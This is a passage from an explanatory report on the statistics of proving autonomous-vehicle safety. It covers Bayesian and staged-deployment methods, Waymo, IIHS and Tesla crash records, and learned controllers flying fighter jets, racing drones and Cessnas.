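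Neither paper proves that software cannot be this reliable. Some complex systems have achieved very low failure rates, but people learned this only after many copies had been in service for years. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, wrote that their basic message still held. They also said they had not set a fixed numerical limit on what engineers can demonstrate, because the limit depends on the system and the evidence. Faster computers had made much longer simulated tests possible, but the main doubt was then whether the test set-up was right.

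Airliners nevertheless fly with complex software. *Bootstrapping confidence in future safety from past safe operation* (Bishop, Povyakalo and Strigini, 2022) reports that Western regulators accept evidence that developers followed demanding practices for writing and checking software, without asking for statistical proof that design faults are rare enough. Machine learning undermines many of those checks, so the developer of a learned controller has to rely more on operating experience, which is the hardest evidence to gather in sufficient quantity.

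### Do minor crashes predict deaths?

Less severe accidents happen much more often than fatal ones, so researchers can measure them sooner. Kalra and Paddock put the US rates at 77 reported injuries and 190 reported crashes per 100 million miles. An 80 percent chance of detecting a 20 percent improvement requires 161 million miles of driving for injuries and 65 million for crashes, compared with 11 billion for deaths.

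To draw a conclusion about deaths from such data, researchers must assume how often the machine's crashes are fatal. Human drivers have about 174 reported crashes for each death. Suppose a machine has 80 percent fewer crashes, or 38 per 100 million miles. If its crashes were as deadly as those of human drivers, its death rate would also be 80 percent lower. But if one in 35 of its crashes killed someone, its death rate would be the same as theirs. Ruling that out by observation would take about 105 crashes without a death, or 275 million miles at this crash rate. Counting crashes instead of deaths therefore does not reduce the miles needed unless there is independent evidence about how severe the crashes are.

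Aviation shows how badly the assumption can fail. In US general aviation, landing accidents are common but rarely fatal, while weather accidents are rare but usually fatal. Based on the 2024 counts, a machine that prevented every landing accident but had twice as many weather accidents would have 309 fewer accidents overall but nine more fatal ones. On the road the error could go in the other direction, because a machine that never drives drunk might reduce deaths by a larger percentage than minor crashes.

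Injury rates are a better guide to death rates than minor collisions are, and serious injury rates are better still, because estimating deaths from them takes less extrapolation. Impact speed and the type of collision also help researchers estimate how likely a crash was to kill. None of these measures reveals a fault that almost never causes a crash but is usually fatal when it does, such as failing to recognise a person lying on a dark motorway.

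Near misses and takeovers by safety drivers are even less direct evidence of how often accidents will happen. Bishop and colleagues say the major concern in using such early indicators is how they relate to actual accidents. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) argue that safety claims should not be based on extrapolating a decline in takeovers. Developers tend to find and fix frequent problems first, so takeovers can fall quickly while rare, dangerous faults remain.

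Comparisons of minor crashes also depend on good records for human drivers. Kalra and Paddock cite an estimate that people crash 382 times per 100 million miles and that about half of those crashes go unreported. A machine that logged every crash and had 250 over that distance would look worse than people if compared with their reported crashes, even though it had crashed less often than the estimated human rate.

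### Adding what engineers know before the test

Engineers have test results, simulations and safety analyses before a car enters traffic. Bayesian inference combines this knowledge with road experience. It starts with a prior, which gives a probability for each possible accident rate, and updates those probabilities as evidence arrives.

Nobody can justify a complete prior. An engineer might be able to defend the statement "I am 90 percent confident that the car meets its design goal" but not know how to divide the other 10 percent among the many worse accident rates. Choosing a convenient curve for the prior fills that gap with assumptions, which can determine the answer when there are few or no accidents to correct them. Conservative Bayesian inference requires only the statement that the engineer can defend. It considers every prior consistent with that statement and uses the one that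 gives the least favourable conclusion.

In an example from Zhao and colleagues, engineers aim for a car with a death rate 100 times lower than that of human drivers, and they are 90 percent confident that it meets this goal. They want to be 95 percent confident that the car is at least as safe as human drivers. In the worst case, there is a 90 percent chance that the car only just meets the goal and a 10 percent chance that it is almost exactly as dangerous as human drivers.

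The starting odds are 9 to 1 in the car's favour, and 95 percent confidence requires odds of 19 to 1. Each mile without a death improves the odds slightly, because a safer car is more likely to complete a mile without one. The distance required is ln(19/9) divided by the difference between the two death rates, or about 69 million miles, a quarter of RAND's figure. Starting at 10 percent confidence raises the distance to 476 million miles. Starting at 50 percent gives about 273 million, almost the same as the 3/n rule.

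The 69-million-mile figure depends mostly on the engineers' prior confidence. If they had been 95 percent confident at the start, they would not have needed to drive at all. Zhao and colleagues suggest that a fairly simple safety system, which conventional methods can verify, could justify strong initial confidence. A track record would be more persuasive, but by Littlewood and Strigini's formula, 90 percent confidence requires eight successes in eight earlier attempts, and each success here would have to be a comparable car that had proved 100 times safer than human drivers.

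The result also depends heavily on there being no deaths. By the same method, one death raises the requirement from 69 million miles to about 1.6 billion. The engineers' 90 percent belief allows for a car so safe that a death would be almost impossible, so in the worst case a death is strong evidence against that belief. With one death, the 3/n approach requires 435 million miles. One of the researchers behind the Bayesian work wrote in *Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, a mailing-list post from December 2025, that "strong claims remain hard to prove".

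Poor records can also undermine the method. A safety monitor that decides whether to stop a car can fail by stopping it for no reason or by missing a real danger, and a log may record that the monitor failed but not which way. *The Impact of Operational-Data Fidelity when Assessing Safety-Critical Autonomous-Vehicle Software* (Salako and Muhammad, 2026) shows that assessors who use such a log can reach dangerously optimistic conclusions, even when they try to interpret it cautiously.

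### Expanding in stages

Developers cannot get enough evidence without putting many vehicles on the road, but they need evidence to justify doing so. *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment* (2020) calls this a "cyclic dependency". In practice, companies start with a few vehicles and add more if nothing goes wrong.

This approach has some mathematical support, because very dangerous machines are likely to cause a death early. A machine ten times as deadly as human drivers has a 95 percent chance of causing at least one death within 27.5 million miles. A company that pauses to check at that point can stop long before the machine does as much harm as it would at full scale.

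Bishop and colleagues work out how quickly such a fleet can grow. They calculate the chance of getting through the next period without an accident, rather than a lifetime accident rate. If engineers start out 92 percent confident that the driving system has no fault that could cause an accident, an accident-free record supports 95 percent confidence that there will be no accident over about five times as much further operation. If they start out 50 percent confident, it supports the same confidence over only one-fifth as much operation as the fleet has already completed. A growing fleet also completes its further operation in less time. If the fleet grows steadily and can operate five times as much as it already has, each accident-free year supports only about another year and a half.

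For vehicles doing limited tasks in a mine or factory, engineers could plausibly have that much confidence. Bishop and colleagues do not expect it for ordinary cars on public roads, and suggest an approximation for early tests there. In one example, engineers are 80 percent confident that the accident rate is no higher than one per 100 million kilometres, and want a 90 percent chance of no accidents. They can run one car in the first month, three in the second and nine in the third. The approximation works for about the first million kilometres (620,000 miles), less than 1 percent of the 69 million miles in Zhao's favourable example.

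Staging therefore limits the harm from a bad system, but it does not prove that a system is as safe as a person. It limits harm less for airliners, because a single failure can kill hundreds of people. Flights without passengers could come first, but no feasible number of stages would produce 3 billion flight hours. On the road, pedestrians and other drivers also bear some of the risk without having agreed to it.

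### What happens to old miles when the software changes?

All these calculations assume the machine stays the same, but developers of automated cars update their software often. Aghazadeh Chakherlou, Salako and Strigini (2022), in *Arguing safety of an improved autonomous vehicle from safe operation*, note that standard statistical methods treat any change to the system or its surroundings as invalidating earlier evidence. If the fleet of 5,000 robotaxis gets new software every month, each version drives about 21 million miles. Even if nobody dies, the 3/n rule can show only that a version causes fewer than about 14 deaths per 100 million miles, a limit about 13 times the human rate.

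Adding up the miles of all versions gives a tighter bound, but only on the average safety of the versions so far, and the latest version could be worse than that average. *How Safe Is Really “Safe Enough” for Autonomous Vehicles?* points out that new equipment and new operating areas can also make past results a less reliable guide to future safety.

Miles driven by the old version can still count if engineers have good reason to think the new version is no worse. In Zhao and colleagues' example, the old version has driven the required 69 million miles without a death. If engineers are certain that the update did no harm, the new version needs no further testing. If they are 99 percent confident, it needs 19 million new miles without a death. If they are 80 percent confident, it needs 170 million, more than the old version needed. The requirement can be higher for the new version because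 engineers were 90 percent confident that the old version met its design goal, but have only a weaker belief about how the new version compares with it.

With a belief of this kind, more clean miles by the old version can, past a certain point, reduce confidence in the new one. An 80 percent chance that the new version is no worse leaves a 20 percent chance that it is worse. In the least favourable case, the new version is worse only if the old version was excellent, so evidence that the old version was excellent makes it more likely that the new one is worse.

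Aghazadeh Chakherlou and colleagues avoid this effect with a stronger assumption, which they call "unconditional improvement". Engineers must be confident that the new version is no worse than the old one, whatever the old one's true accident rate. Their example is a system that gains an independent safety monitor, so that it should fail only where the old system would also have failed. Even then, engineers would have to justify the assumption carefully for a car, because a monitor that stops the car unnecessarily on a motorway could cause a crash.

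Under this assumption, miles driven by the old version always help, but only up to a limit. If engineers are 90 percent confident that the update did no harm, no number of those miles can make them more than 90 percent confident that the new version is safe enough. To reach 95 percent in the earlier example, the new version would still need up to 69 million miles of its own.

After retraining a neural network, engineers cannot assume that its new failures are a subset of the old ones, because training that improves how a car responds to cyclists can change the same internal numbers that determine how it responds to pedestrians. Littlewood and Strigini warned in 1993 that even in conventional software, there is no limit to the harm a bad fix can do.

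A developer could instead update the learned controller but leave a separate safety system unchanged. If that safety system prevents most accidents, the car's overall accident rate might stay roughly constant across updates. Zhao and colleagues suggest this as a possible reason to keep counting miles driven before an update, but they call it only a first approximation, because each update can change the errors that the safety system has to catch.

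## What does the record of driverless cars show?

Waymo's robotaxis injure people far less often than human drivers do on the same city streets. Waymo reports 82 percent fewer injury crashes over 271.3 million rider-only miles. The Insurance Institute for Highway Safety (IIHS), a research body funded by US insurers, found 81 percent fewer over an earlier part of those miles. The record is still too short to show whether the cars also reduce deaths. Tesla and other companies publish too little data for an equally good comparison. Waymo's system is also specialised for driving cars, whatever general-purpose models contribute to it.

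### Waymo's crash rates through June 2026

Waymo publishes its crash rates and the data behind them. Compared with average human drivers covering the same distance in the same places, its cars had 95 percent fewer crashes that seriously injured or killed someone. They had 82 percent fewer crashes in which an airbag inflated in any vehicle, and 82 percent fewer in which anyone reported an injury. These figures include crashes that were someone else's fault. They imply that Waymo had about 183 injury crashes where human drivers would have had about 1,024, and three serious ones instead of about 58.

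| City | Rider-only miles (millions) | Injury crashes per million miles: Waymo | Injury crashes per million miles: human baseline | Difference | Serious or fatal crashes per million miles: Waymo / human baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phoenix | 92.1 | 0.56 | 1.95 | −71% | 0.01 / 0.10 |
| San Francisco | 82.4 | 0.67 | 6.71 | −90% | 0.02 / 0.39 |
| Los Angeles | 67.1 | 0.86 | 2.49 | −65% | 0.00 / 0.15 |
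| Austin | 21.1 | 0.52 | 3.25 | −84% | 0.00 / 0.17 |
| Atlanta | 8.6 | 0.81 | 6.44 | −87% | 0.00 / 0.22 |
| All | 271.3 | 0.67 | 3.77 | −82% | 0.01 / 0.21 |

Waymo's injury rate differs little between cities, but the human baseline is more than three times as high in San Francisco as in Phoenix. The size of the reduction in each city therefore depends mostly on the baseline. If the San Francisco baseline were twice as high as it should be, the true reduction there would be 80 percent instead of 90. Waymo has had no serious crashes in Atlanta, but this is weak evidence so far because human drivers would have had only about two over the same distance.

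Waymo avoided the most injury crashes at junctions, where it had 15 with other vehicles, compared with an expected 404 for human drivers, a reduction of 96 percent. The percentage reduction was smallest for rear-end crashes. Waymo had 88 of those, almost half its injury crashes, compared with an expected 169. They include crashes in which another driver hits a Waymo from behind, which the Waymo can do little to prevent. Injury crashes with pedestrians fell by 93 percent and those with cyclists by 86 percent.

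### How Waymo builds the comparison

Waymo counts its own crashes using the reports that companies must file under the Standing General Order, a federal rule on crashes involving automated vehicles. For human drivers, it uses police crash records and state estimates of miles driven. It limits the human data to passenger vehicles in the counties where it operates, on the types of road its robotaxis use, and leaves out freeways.

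It then adjusts for where in each city its cars drive, because crashes are more common in dense areas. For example, if people have six crashes per million miles downtown and two in the suburbs, and do a fifth of their driving downtown, their citywide rate is 2.8. A robotaxi fleet that does 70 percent of its driving downtown should instead be compared with a human rate of 4.8. If that fleet also had 2.8 crashes per million miles, its rate would equal the citywide human rate but be 42 percent lower than that of people driving the same mix of streets.

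Waymo also corrects for crashes that nobody reports to the police. It uses a national estimate that 32 percent of injury crashes go unreported, so it raises the police count by about 47 percent. Without this correction, its cars would still have 74 percent fewer injury crashes. The estimate may not fit every city, but Waymo makes no such correction for serious crashes or airbag crashes, where the reductions are at least as large.

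Waymo also counts crashed vehicles rather than crashes. When two human drivers collide, the police record one crash, but two vehicles have crashed. In 2022, US drivers had 1.9 police-reported crashes and 3.3 crashed vehicles per million miles. Comparing a robotaxi fleet's crashes with the lower figure would make the fleet look almost twice as bad as it was. Waymo leaves out crashes in which nothing touched its car, such as when a robotaxi brakes suddenly and two cars behind it hit each other. This could favour Waymo, but police data on human drivers have the same gap.

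Waymo calculates 95 percent confidence intervals by assuming that crashes follow a Poisson process. With only three serious crashes, the estimate is quite uncertain. If the human baseline is exact, the same method gives a reduction in serious crashes of between 85 and 99 percent.

Kusano and colleagues, who work on Waymo's safety research, published the method in the peer-reviewed journal *Traffic Injury Prevention* in 2025, with results for 56.7 million miles. According to eWeek's *Waymo’s Safety Stats Are So Good, Even the Skeptics Are Running Out*, they found 85 percent fewer suspected serious injuries and 92 percent fewer pedestrian crashes. Waymo releases each crash's report number and its own mileage in each area, so other researchers can repeat the analysis, though they have to rely on Waymo's mileage figures.

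The reported reduction in serious crashes has grown with each recent update, but this is weaker evidence of improvement than it seems. Waymo reported a 92 percent reduction at about 170 million miles, and Waymo (2026) reported 94 percent at 220 million. At the current baseline, all of these percentages correspond to about three serious crashes. The percentage probably rose because the fleet drove 100 million more miles without another serious crash.

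### What IIHS found

IIHS did its own count of crashes from the federal reports for 2021 to 2024. Its *Waymo's driverless cars crash less often than people* (2026) explains that the raw reports match police records poorly. Companies had to report very minor events, such as a car scraping its underside while entering a car park, whereas people leave about half of all crashes unreported. Driverless cars also carry expensive sensors, so a light knock can exceed the damage threshold for a report.

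The researchers removed hundreds of duplicate records, along with cases in which the automation was off, the car was not on a public road, or no real crash took place. That left 736 crashes. They judged from the impact, damage and injuries whether a reasonable person would have reported each one to the police. A crash counted as reportable if an airbag inflated, but not if someone complained of pain and then left the scene. Only 22 percent of the crashes were judged reportable. Waymo's cars were in 89 of these, and in 64 of the 89 the Waymo had no human driver.

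Over about 50 million driverless miles, Waymo's rate of police-reportable crashes was 68 percent below that of human drivers in the same places. The rate was 76 percent lower in Phoenix, 71 percent lower in Los Angeles and 35 percent lower in San Francisco. In Austin it was 4 percent higher, but the sample was small because Waymo had only begun limited operation there in 2024.

The 68 percent is lower than Waymo's 82 percent mainly because it covers all police-reportable crashes, not just those that cause injuries. Most police-reportable crashes only damage property, and Waymo's advantage seems to be smaller for those. For injury crashes, IIHS found a reduction of 81 percent, almost identical to Waymo's figure. The two studies also cover different periods, and IIHS describes no adjustment for the neighbourhoods where robotaxis drive most. The lack of adjustment could explain part of the gap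 in San Francisco, where the human crash rate is especially high in the areas Waymo serves.

The IIHS method might also understate the difference, because it counts every Waymo crash that a reasonable person would have reported, but some people do not report such crashes. However, the researchers had to rely on Waymo for its mileage and for descriptions of many of its crashes, so their independent analysis uses data largely from the company.

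IIHS could not calculate rates for Cruise, which had 50 police-reportable crashes, or Zoox, which had 10, because companies do not have to disclose how far their cars drive. A similar comparison for Chinese companies that run driverless taxis, such as Baidu, would need crash reports, driverless mileage and police records from the same streets.

### Do the cars cause fewer deaths?

At the 2025 US rate of 1.10 deaths per 100 million miles, about three deaths would be expected if people drove Waymo's 271.3 million miles. The national rate is only a rough guide, because it includes freeways, rural roads and every type of vehicle. Waymo counts crashed vehicles rather than deaths, so the comparable figure for human drivers would be somewhat higher, perhaps three to five vehicles in fatal crashes.

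Waymo's cars have been in fatal crashes. On 19 January 2025, a Tesla travelling at about 95 mph hit several stopped vehicles in San Francisco and killed a man, according to Humanoid Liability, a website that tracks such incidents. One of the stopped vehicles was an empty Waymo at a red light. NBC Bay Area called the collision the first fatal crash involving a driverless car.

Another death occurred after the June cut-off, in Dallas, which is not among the five cities in Waymo's data. CBS News' *Man dies after being hit by car, causing him to hit Waymo* (2026) reports that a car hit a man in August and sent him into a Waymo in the opposite lane. Alvarez's *Waymo involved in a fatal accident in Dallas (not at fault)* (2026) reports that the Waymo was empty and had begun to slow down, and that police said nobody was at fault.

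Waymo counts fatal crashes as serious crashes, so its data through June should contain no more than three fatal crashes, unless police reports are still missing. If the San Francisco death was the only one, the method behind RAND's 275-million-mile calculation gives an upper bound on Waymo's death rate of 1.75 per 100 million miles, about 60 percent above the national rate. The bound would be 2.86 with three deaths, and would roughly equal the national rate even with none.

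Waymo's record includes a death in a crash that began with a speeding Tesla. The human death rate also includes blameless drivers, such as those waiting at red lights, so leaving blameless crashes out of Waymo's record would mean leaving them out of the human one too. Waymo says it has not driven far enough for a statistically significant result on deaths.

The data on serious injuries are a better guide to the risk of death. If a driver has 95 percent fewer serious crashes than the average driver, each crash would have to be about 20 times as deadly for the two to kill the same number of people. Nothing in the known crashes suggests this. Only a rare and unusually lethal fault would make the crashes that deadly, though three serious crashes are too few to rule one out.

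The 95 percent figure may fall in later updates. The Machine Record, a public log of AI incidents, includes at least four serious crashes involving Waymos between July and November 2026. *A car that had struck a pedestrian on Venice Boulevard* describes one in Los Angeles in July, in which a car hit a pedestrian and then crossed into the path of a Waymo. The log also reproduces Waymo's account of a September crash in Los Angeles, in which a speeding SUV crossed several lanes and hit a Waymo head-on. In Atlanta in October, according to the log, a speeding car hit an SUV and then a Waymo that had stopped to avoid it. In Phoenix in November, an oncoming vehicle hit a stopped Waymo and pushed it into another Waymo, and the log reports life-threatening injuries to one person.

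If the fleet kept up its spring pace, it drove roughly 80 million miles in those months. Human drivers would have had about 17 serious crashes over that distance, and Waymo would have had about one at its earlier rate. Police may class some of the injuries as less serious, and other crashes may be missing from the log. If all four count as serious, Waymo's total would be about seven serious crashes in 350 million miles, still about 90 percent below the human baseline.

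### Did Waymo have an easier job?

A robotaxi company chooses where and when its cars drive. Waymo's comparison accounts for the choice of streets but not for the time of day, because the states publish only annual averages of miles driven. Crash rates are higher late at night, so if robotaxis do a larger share of their driving then than people do, the human baseline is too low and Waymo's advantage is larger than it appears, while a smaller share would mean the advantage is overstated. None of the five cities gets much snow, so snow doesn't bias the comparison, but the results also don't show how safely the cars drive in it.

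Waymo has also driven few miles on freeways, and its comparison with human drivers covers only surface streets. Freeways have fewer crashes per mile, but those crashes happen at higher speeds, and a car has to detect hazards from farther away. An 82 percent reduction on city streets is therefore no reason to expect the same on freeways, and it would be wrong to apply Waymo's percentages to all US driving.

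Waymo's cars are also newer than the average car. New cars have features such as automatic emergency braking, so some of the difference might come from the car and not the driver. Researchers from Waymo and the reinsurance company Swiss Re tested this with insurance claims over 25 million miles. Waymo had 88 percent fewer property damage claims and 92 percent fewer bodily injury claims than all human-driven cars. Compared with human-driven cars from model years 2018 to 2021, it had 86 and 90 percent fewer. Those newer cars had only about 14 to 20 percent fewer claims than the average human-driven car, so vehicle age explains little of Waymo's advantage.

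An empty robotaxi has no occupant to injure, which lowers the number of injury crashes even if it drives no better than a person. But airbags inflate whether or not anyone is aboard, and crashes in which one inflated fell by 82 percent, the same as injury crashes. Empty seats also cannot explain the even larger reduction in pedestrian injuries.

A sober, attentive driver would be a tougher comparison than the average driver. In the earlier drunk-driving example, sober drivers had a death rate 28 percent below the average. If their injury crash rate were also 28 percent below the average, Waymo would still have about 75 percent fewer injury crashes than sober drivers.

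Waymo also pools data from every software version since it began driverless service, so older miles could hide a recent decline in safety. However, the fleet is growing so quickly that almost a fifth of the total miles came from April to June 2026.

### Help from outside the car

When a situation is unclear, Waymo's software can request information from a remote human agent. The agent responds, and the software continues to drive. Waymo says this help is one reason it has been able to expand safely. Its crash rates were recorded with this help available, so they can't show how safe the cars would be without it.

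Remote advice probably explains little of the low injury rate, since most injury crashes develop within a second or two. If a cyclist swerves in front of a robotaxi, a remote agent has no time to read and answer a question. Agents can help more with slower problems, such as a blocked lane or confusing cones, where a wrong decision might lead to danger later.

Agents can also introduce mistakes. In January 2026, a Waymo in Austin asked an agent in Michigan about a stopped school bus. The agent answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out, according to the NTSB, the federal agency that investigates transport accidents. Nobody was hurt, and human drivers passed the same bus, but the incident was one of several school-bus violations by Waymos in the city. The same month, a Waymo hit a child in Santa Monica, causing minor injuries. An agent became involved only after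 the impact and, according to the NTSB, called the emergency services and directed the car to the kerb.

Tesla also lets remote staff steer its cars. SelfDrivingCars360 reports that the company told regulators it allows this below 10 mph, to reposition a car or free it from a difficult spot. In July 2025 a remote operator drove a stuck robotaxi over a kerb and into a metal fence at 8 mph, and in January 2026 another drove one into a construction barricade at 9 mph. Electrek (2026) describes a third such crash, in Houston, and notes that Tesla does not disclose how often its operators intervene.

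*Tesla FSD and Robotxis Become Less Safe Than Humans* (Motorhead, 2026), from a newsletter critical of Tesla, counted five crashes by September 2026 in which a person was driving a Tesla remotely, and found no remote driving in more than 2,700 crash reports from Waymo and Zoox. Loynds (2026) writes in *Tesla's Cybercab Has Crashed 8 Times Already, Electrek Reports* that every remote takeover in Tesla's crash reports ended in a collision. That is true by definition, because a takeover that went well would not appear in a crash report. But the five cases show that the software sometimes got stuck and needed a person to drive, and that Tesla's driverless record partly depends on how well those people drive.

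### Tesla's robotaxis

Tesla began its robotaxi service in Austin in June 2025 with about a dozen cars, each with a safety driver. It reported 14 crashes in the first eight months, according to Bloomberg's *Tesla’s Austin Robotaxis Report 14 Crashes in First Eight Months* (2026). EVXL's *Tesla’s Own Data Shows Its Robotaxis Crash 4x More Than Human Drivers* (2026) estimates that the cars drove 800,000 miles in that time, or one crash per 57,000 miles. Tesla's own figure for average drivers is one minor collision per 229,000 miles, so by this comparison the robotaxis crash about four times as often as people. Fortune (2026) makes the same comparison and says that federal data make the robotaxis look even worse.

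The robotaxi count in these comparisons includes tiny impacts, while the human figures leave many out, a mismatch that IIHS worked hard to remove. If only 22 percent of Tesla's 14 crashes were serious enough for an ordinary driver to report, as IIHS found for other companies, the rate would be about 3.9 per million miles, compared with a national rate of 3.3 vehicles in police-reported crashes per million miles. However, the federal threshold for reporting minor damage rose in 2025, so more than 22 percent of Tesla's crashes would probably qualify. The safety drivers may also have prevented some crashes. The figures therefore do not show that Tesla's robotaxis were four times as dangerous as human drivers, but they also provide no evidence that the robotaxis were safer.

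For most of this period, outsiders could not judge Tesla's crashes. Tesla was the only operator of automated vehicles that blacked out every crash description as confidential business information. It released all 17 descriptions in May 2026. Electrek's *Tesla finally reveals what happened in 17 'Robotaxi' crashes* concluded that the automated system was not at fault in most of the crashes, although a few were worrying.

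Tesla started removing the safety drivers in January 2026. In July it said its unsupervised robotaxis had driven more than 380,000 miles with "zero notable incidents" (Compton, 2026, *Tesla touts 380,000 unsupervised robotaxi miles with ‘zero notable incidents’*). Motorhead counts 24 driverless crashes in nearly 2 million miles through September. The two accounts may both be accurate, depending on what Tesla means by "notable", because many of its crashes were very minor. In one, the recorded speed was 0.4 mph, and in another a car hit a pothole.

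Tesla's driverless crashes rose from three a month between May and July to nine in August and six in September, as Motorhead points out, but its fleet was growing quickly and the number of crashes per mile probably fell. About nine crashes came in roughly the first half million miles and 15 in the next million and a half, or about 12 per million miles overall. Waymo and Zoox together have filed about ten reports for every million miles in Waymo's published record, although many of those reports date from when the reporting rules were stricter, and some involve supervised testing. Tesla has had too few crashes to tell whether its true rate is higher or lower than Waymo's.

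Injuries would be a better measure, but Tesla's cars have not driven far enough for a reliable comparison. At the crash rates in Waymo's human baseline for Austin, human drivers would have six or seven injury crashes in 2 million miles, and a one in three chance of a serious one. Motorhead mentions a driverless crash in August or September that put someone in hospital. A fair comparison would require Tesla's mileage in each city and the severity of every injury.

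The Austin results may not apply elsewhere either. In a May 2026 Reuters investigation, reprinted by Carrier Management (2026), former Tesla workers said the company spent months filming the service area and training its software on particular streets. Tesla's chief executive, Elon Musk, had said the system did not need detailed local maps. Federal regulators are also considering a petition, recorded in NHTSA's *ODI Resume* (2026), which alleges that the robotaxis speed in school zones but lists no crashes.

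### Tesla's claims about supervised driving

Tesla makes much larger safety claims for Full Self-Driving (FSD), the driver assistance system in its customers' cars. A person must supervise FSD at all times, which makes it a Level 2 system. In 2025 Tesla executives said a car using FSD was ten times safer than a human driver. Tesla later put the figure at seven times.

Reuters found that Tesla got the tenfold figure by comparing its own crashes in which an airbag inflated with all US crashes in which a vehicle needed a tow truck, many of which were too mild to set off an airbag. Marco Benedetti, a researcher at the University of Michigan and a former NHTSA statistician, repeated the calculation with airbag crashes on both sides, and the advantage fell from ten times to about three. Tesla's sevenfold claim relies on the same mismatched comparison, so a similar correction would reduce it to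 a little over two.

Other differences could account for some or all of the remaining advantage. The average Tesla is 4.1 years old, while the average US vehicle is 12.8 years old, and older vehicles often lack modern safety features. Drivers use FSD mostly on highways, where crashes are rarer, and can switch it off when traffic becomes difficult. Tesla counts a crash only if FSD was on at the time or in the previous five seconds, whereas federal rules use 30 seconds. Tesla would therefore leave out a crash that happened eight seconds after the driver grabbed the wheel to escape a dangerous manoeuvre.

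In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal asked NHTSA to examine these claims. They added in their letter (Office of Senator Markey, 2026) that Tesla collects its data over mobile connections, so it may receive nothing from a crash that destroys the car's communications equipment. Its count could therefore miss some of the worst crashes. Tesla did not answer Reuters's detailed questions. It still promotes FSD as safer than human driving while warning on its website that the system needs active supervision.

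Even with perfect data, the comparison would show only how safe people are when they drive with FSD, not how safe FSD would be on its own. Former employees told Reuters they had seen videos of drivers taking over at the last second when the system failed to recognise pedestrians in crosswalks. Because those drivers prevented a collision, such cases make FSD look safer.

Some supervised drives have ended in deaths. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, identified three more fatal US crashes in which Tesla had reported that FSD or its older system, Autopilot, was on. Redactions in the federal records limit what outsiders can learn about the causes. To tell whether the systems make driving more or less dangerous, researchers would also need the number of miles driven with them on each type of road and a comparable death rate for people driving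 similar cars unaided.

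## What have automated and learned systems done in real aircraft?

Aviation has no counterpart to Waymo's record. Learned controllers have flown a fighter jet in mock dogfights and beaten champion drone pilots, and an automated Cessna has crossed the United States without its safety pilot touching the controls. These flights demonstrate skill, but they total far too few hours to measure an accident rate. Delivery drones have flown much more, but they are small and carry nobody, so their record is weak evidence about aircraft with people aboard.

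### Fighter jets

The X-62A VISTA is a heavily modified F-16 that the US Air Force Test Pilot School uses to test new technology. According to AFRL, the Air Force's research laboratory, AI agents flew the jet through combat manoeuvres against simulated opponents on 12 flights in December 2022. The AI was in control for more than 17 hours, according to 50SkyShades' *VISTA X-62 Advancing Autonomy and Changing the Face of Air Power*, a repost of a press release from the aircraft's developer, Lockheed Martin. DARPA (2023), the Pentagon's research agency, quoted a team member who reported no major issues but "some differences compared to simulation-based results".

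In September 2023, AI flew the X-62A in mock dogfights against a human-piloted F-16. Defense News' *US Air Force stages dogfights with AI-flown fighter jet* (2024) reports that the jets flew at up to 1,200 mph, came within 2,000 feet of each other, and began some fights with the AI at a disadvantage. Two pilots sat in the X-62A to monitor the AI and switch between AI agents. *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* (Kohler, 2024) reports that they could disengage the AI at any time but never had to during the dogfights.

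Officials declined to say how often the AI won. In earlier simulated dogfights, AI agents had beaten human pilots all five times, but those agents had not learned to follow safety rules, including those that stop a pilot from damaging the jet. An agent that had to obey the rules might have won less often.

The X-62A made 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, which lasted about 30 hours in total if they were as long on average as the first 12. The team changed more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software over those flights, so no single version flew for long. This suited the programme's purpose, which was to show that AI agents could be tested safely in air combat.

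In May 2024, Air Force Secretary Frank Kendall rode in the X-62A during a mock dogfight, and neither he nor the test pilot touched the controls, according to Abend in *Replacing Airline Pilots With AI*. In April 2026, AI agents on the X-62A used live infrared sensor data to find and approach other aircraft. D'Urso (2026), in *X-62 VISTA Conducts AI-Controlled Intercepts with IRST Pod*, counts 27 such intercepts in eight flights. The same month, engineers tested rules that keep an AI agent within set operating limits, according to Kohler in *X-62 VISTA sets precedents with Mission Systems Upgrades*.

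DARPA (2026) announced in July that an AI agent had also flown a standard F-16 fitted with a conversion kit. A pilot stays in the cockpit and can switch between human and AI control. The programme's manager said that "many hard questions remain" about how well combat AI performs and how far people can trust it.

### Racing drones

Researchers can fly a racing drone at its limits and find out how often it fails, because a crash costs little and hurts nobody. *Champion-level drone racing using deep reinforcement learning* (Kaufmann, Bauersfeld and colleagues, 2023) describes Swift, a drone that raced three human champions through a course of seven gates. One neural network found the gates in the camera images. Conventional algorithms combined its output with motion measurements to estimate the drone's position, and a second network turned that estimate into commands for thrust and rotation.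 The researchers trained the second network by reinforcement learning in a simulator, which they had made more realistic with data from the actual track.

Swift won 15 of 25 races and set the fastest time. It lost eight races through collisions, four with the opponent's drone and four with a gate, and two because it was slower. Swift had no information about its opponent, so it flew just as aggressively when it was well ahead. Human pilots could slow down to protect a lead. They could also carry on after a crash if the drone still worked, and they coped with changes in lighting that could make Swift's perception fail.

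In April 2025, a drone from Delft University of Technology beat three human world champions in a knockout tournament in Abu Dhabi. *MonoRace* (Bahnam, Ferede and colleagues, 2026) describes the drone, which had a single camera and no external tracking system and reached 100 km/h. One neural network identified the gates, and another sent commands directly to the motors 500 times a second. The human pilots recorded no finishing time in any of their three heats against the drone, and in the final the drone did not record one either. None of the other AI teams reached the semi-finals.

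The Delft team trained several versions of the motor network, and the faster ones were less reliable. The most reliable version succeeded on 38 of its 43 flights (88.4 percent). Each flight took a little over 20 seconds, so there was about one failure for every three or four minutes of flying. Most of the failures were due to hardware or development work, and the drone was racing, so this rate can't predict how a similar network would perform in an aircraft flown cautiously. But the results show that a controller can beat world champions with a failure rate far too high for any aircraft with people aboard.

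Performance can also depend on how well researchers have measured the surroundings. *On Your Own* (2025) describes another autonomous racing drone, which outperformed professional pilots in an arena fitted with tracking instruments and was competitive with a champion in an arena without such instruments.

### Automated Cessnas

Merlin, a Boston company, is one of several automating the Cessna Caravan, a single-engine aircraft that often carries freight. In *AI is learning to fly airplanes*, Muntean describes a flight over Rhode Island for CNN on which a language-processing model received spoken instructions from a mock air traffic controller and replied by radio in a synthetic voice. The test pilot said "Authorize" before the aircraft turned to a new course. Later the system flew the final approach and landed in a slight crosswind while the pilot kept his hands off the controls.

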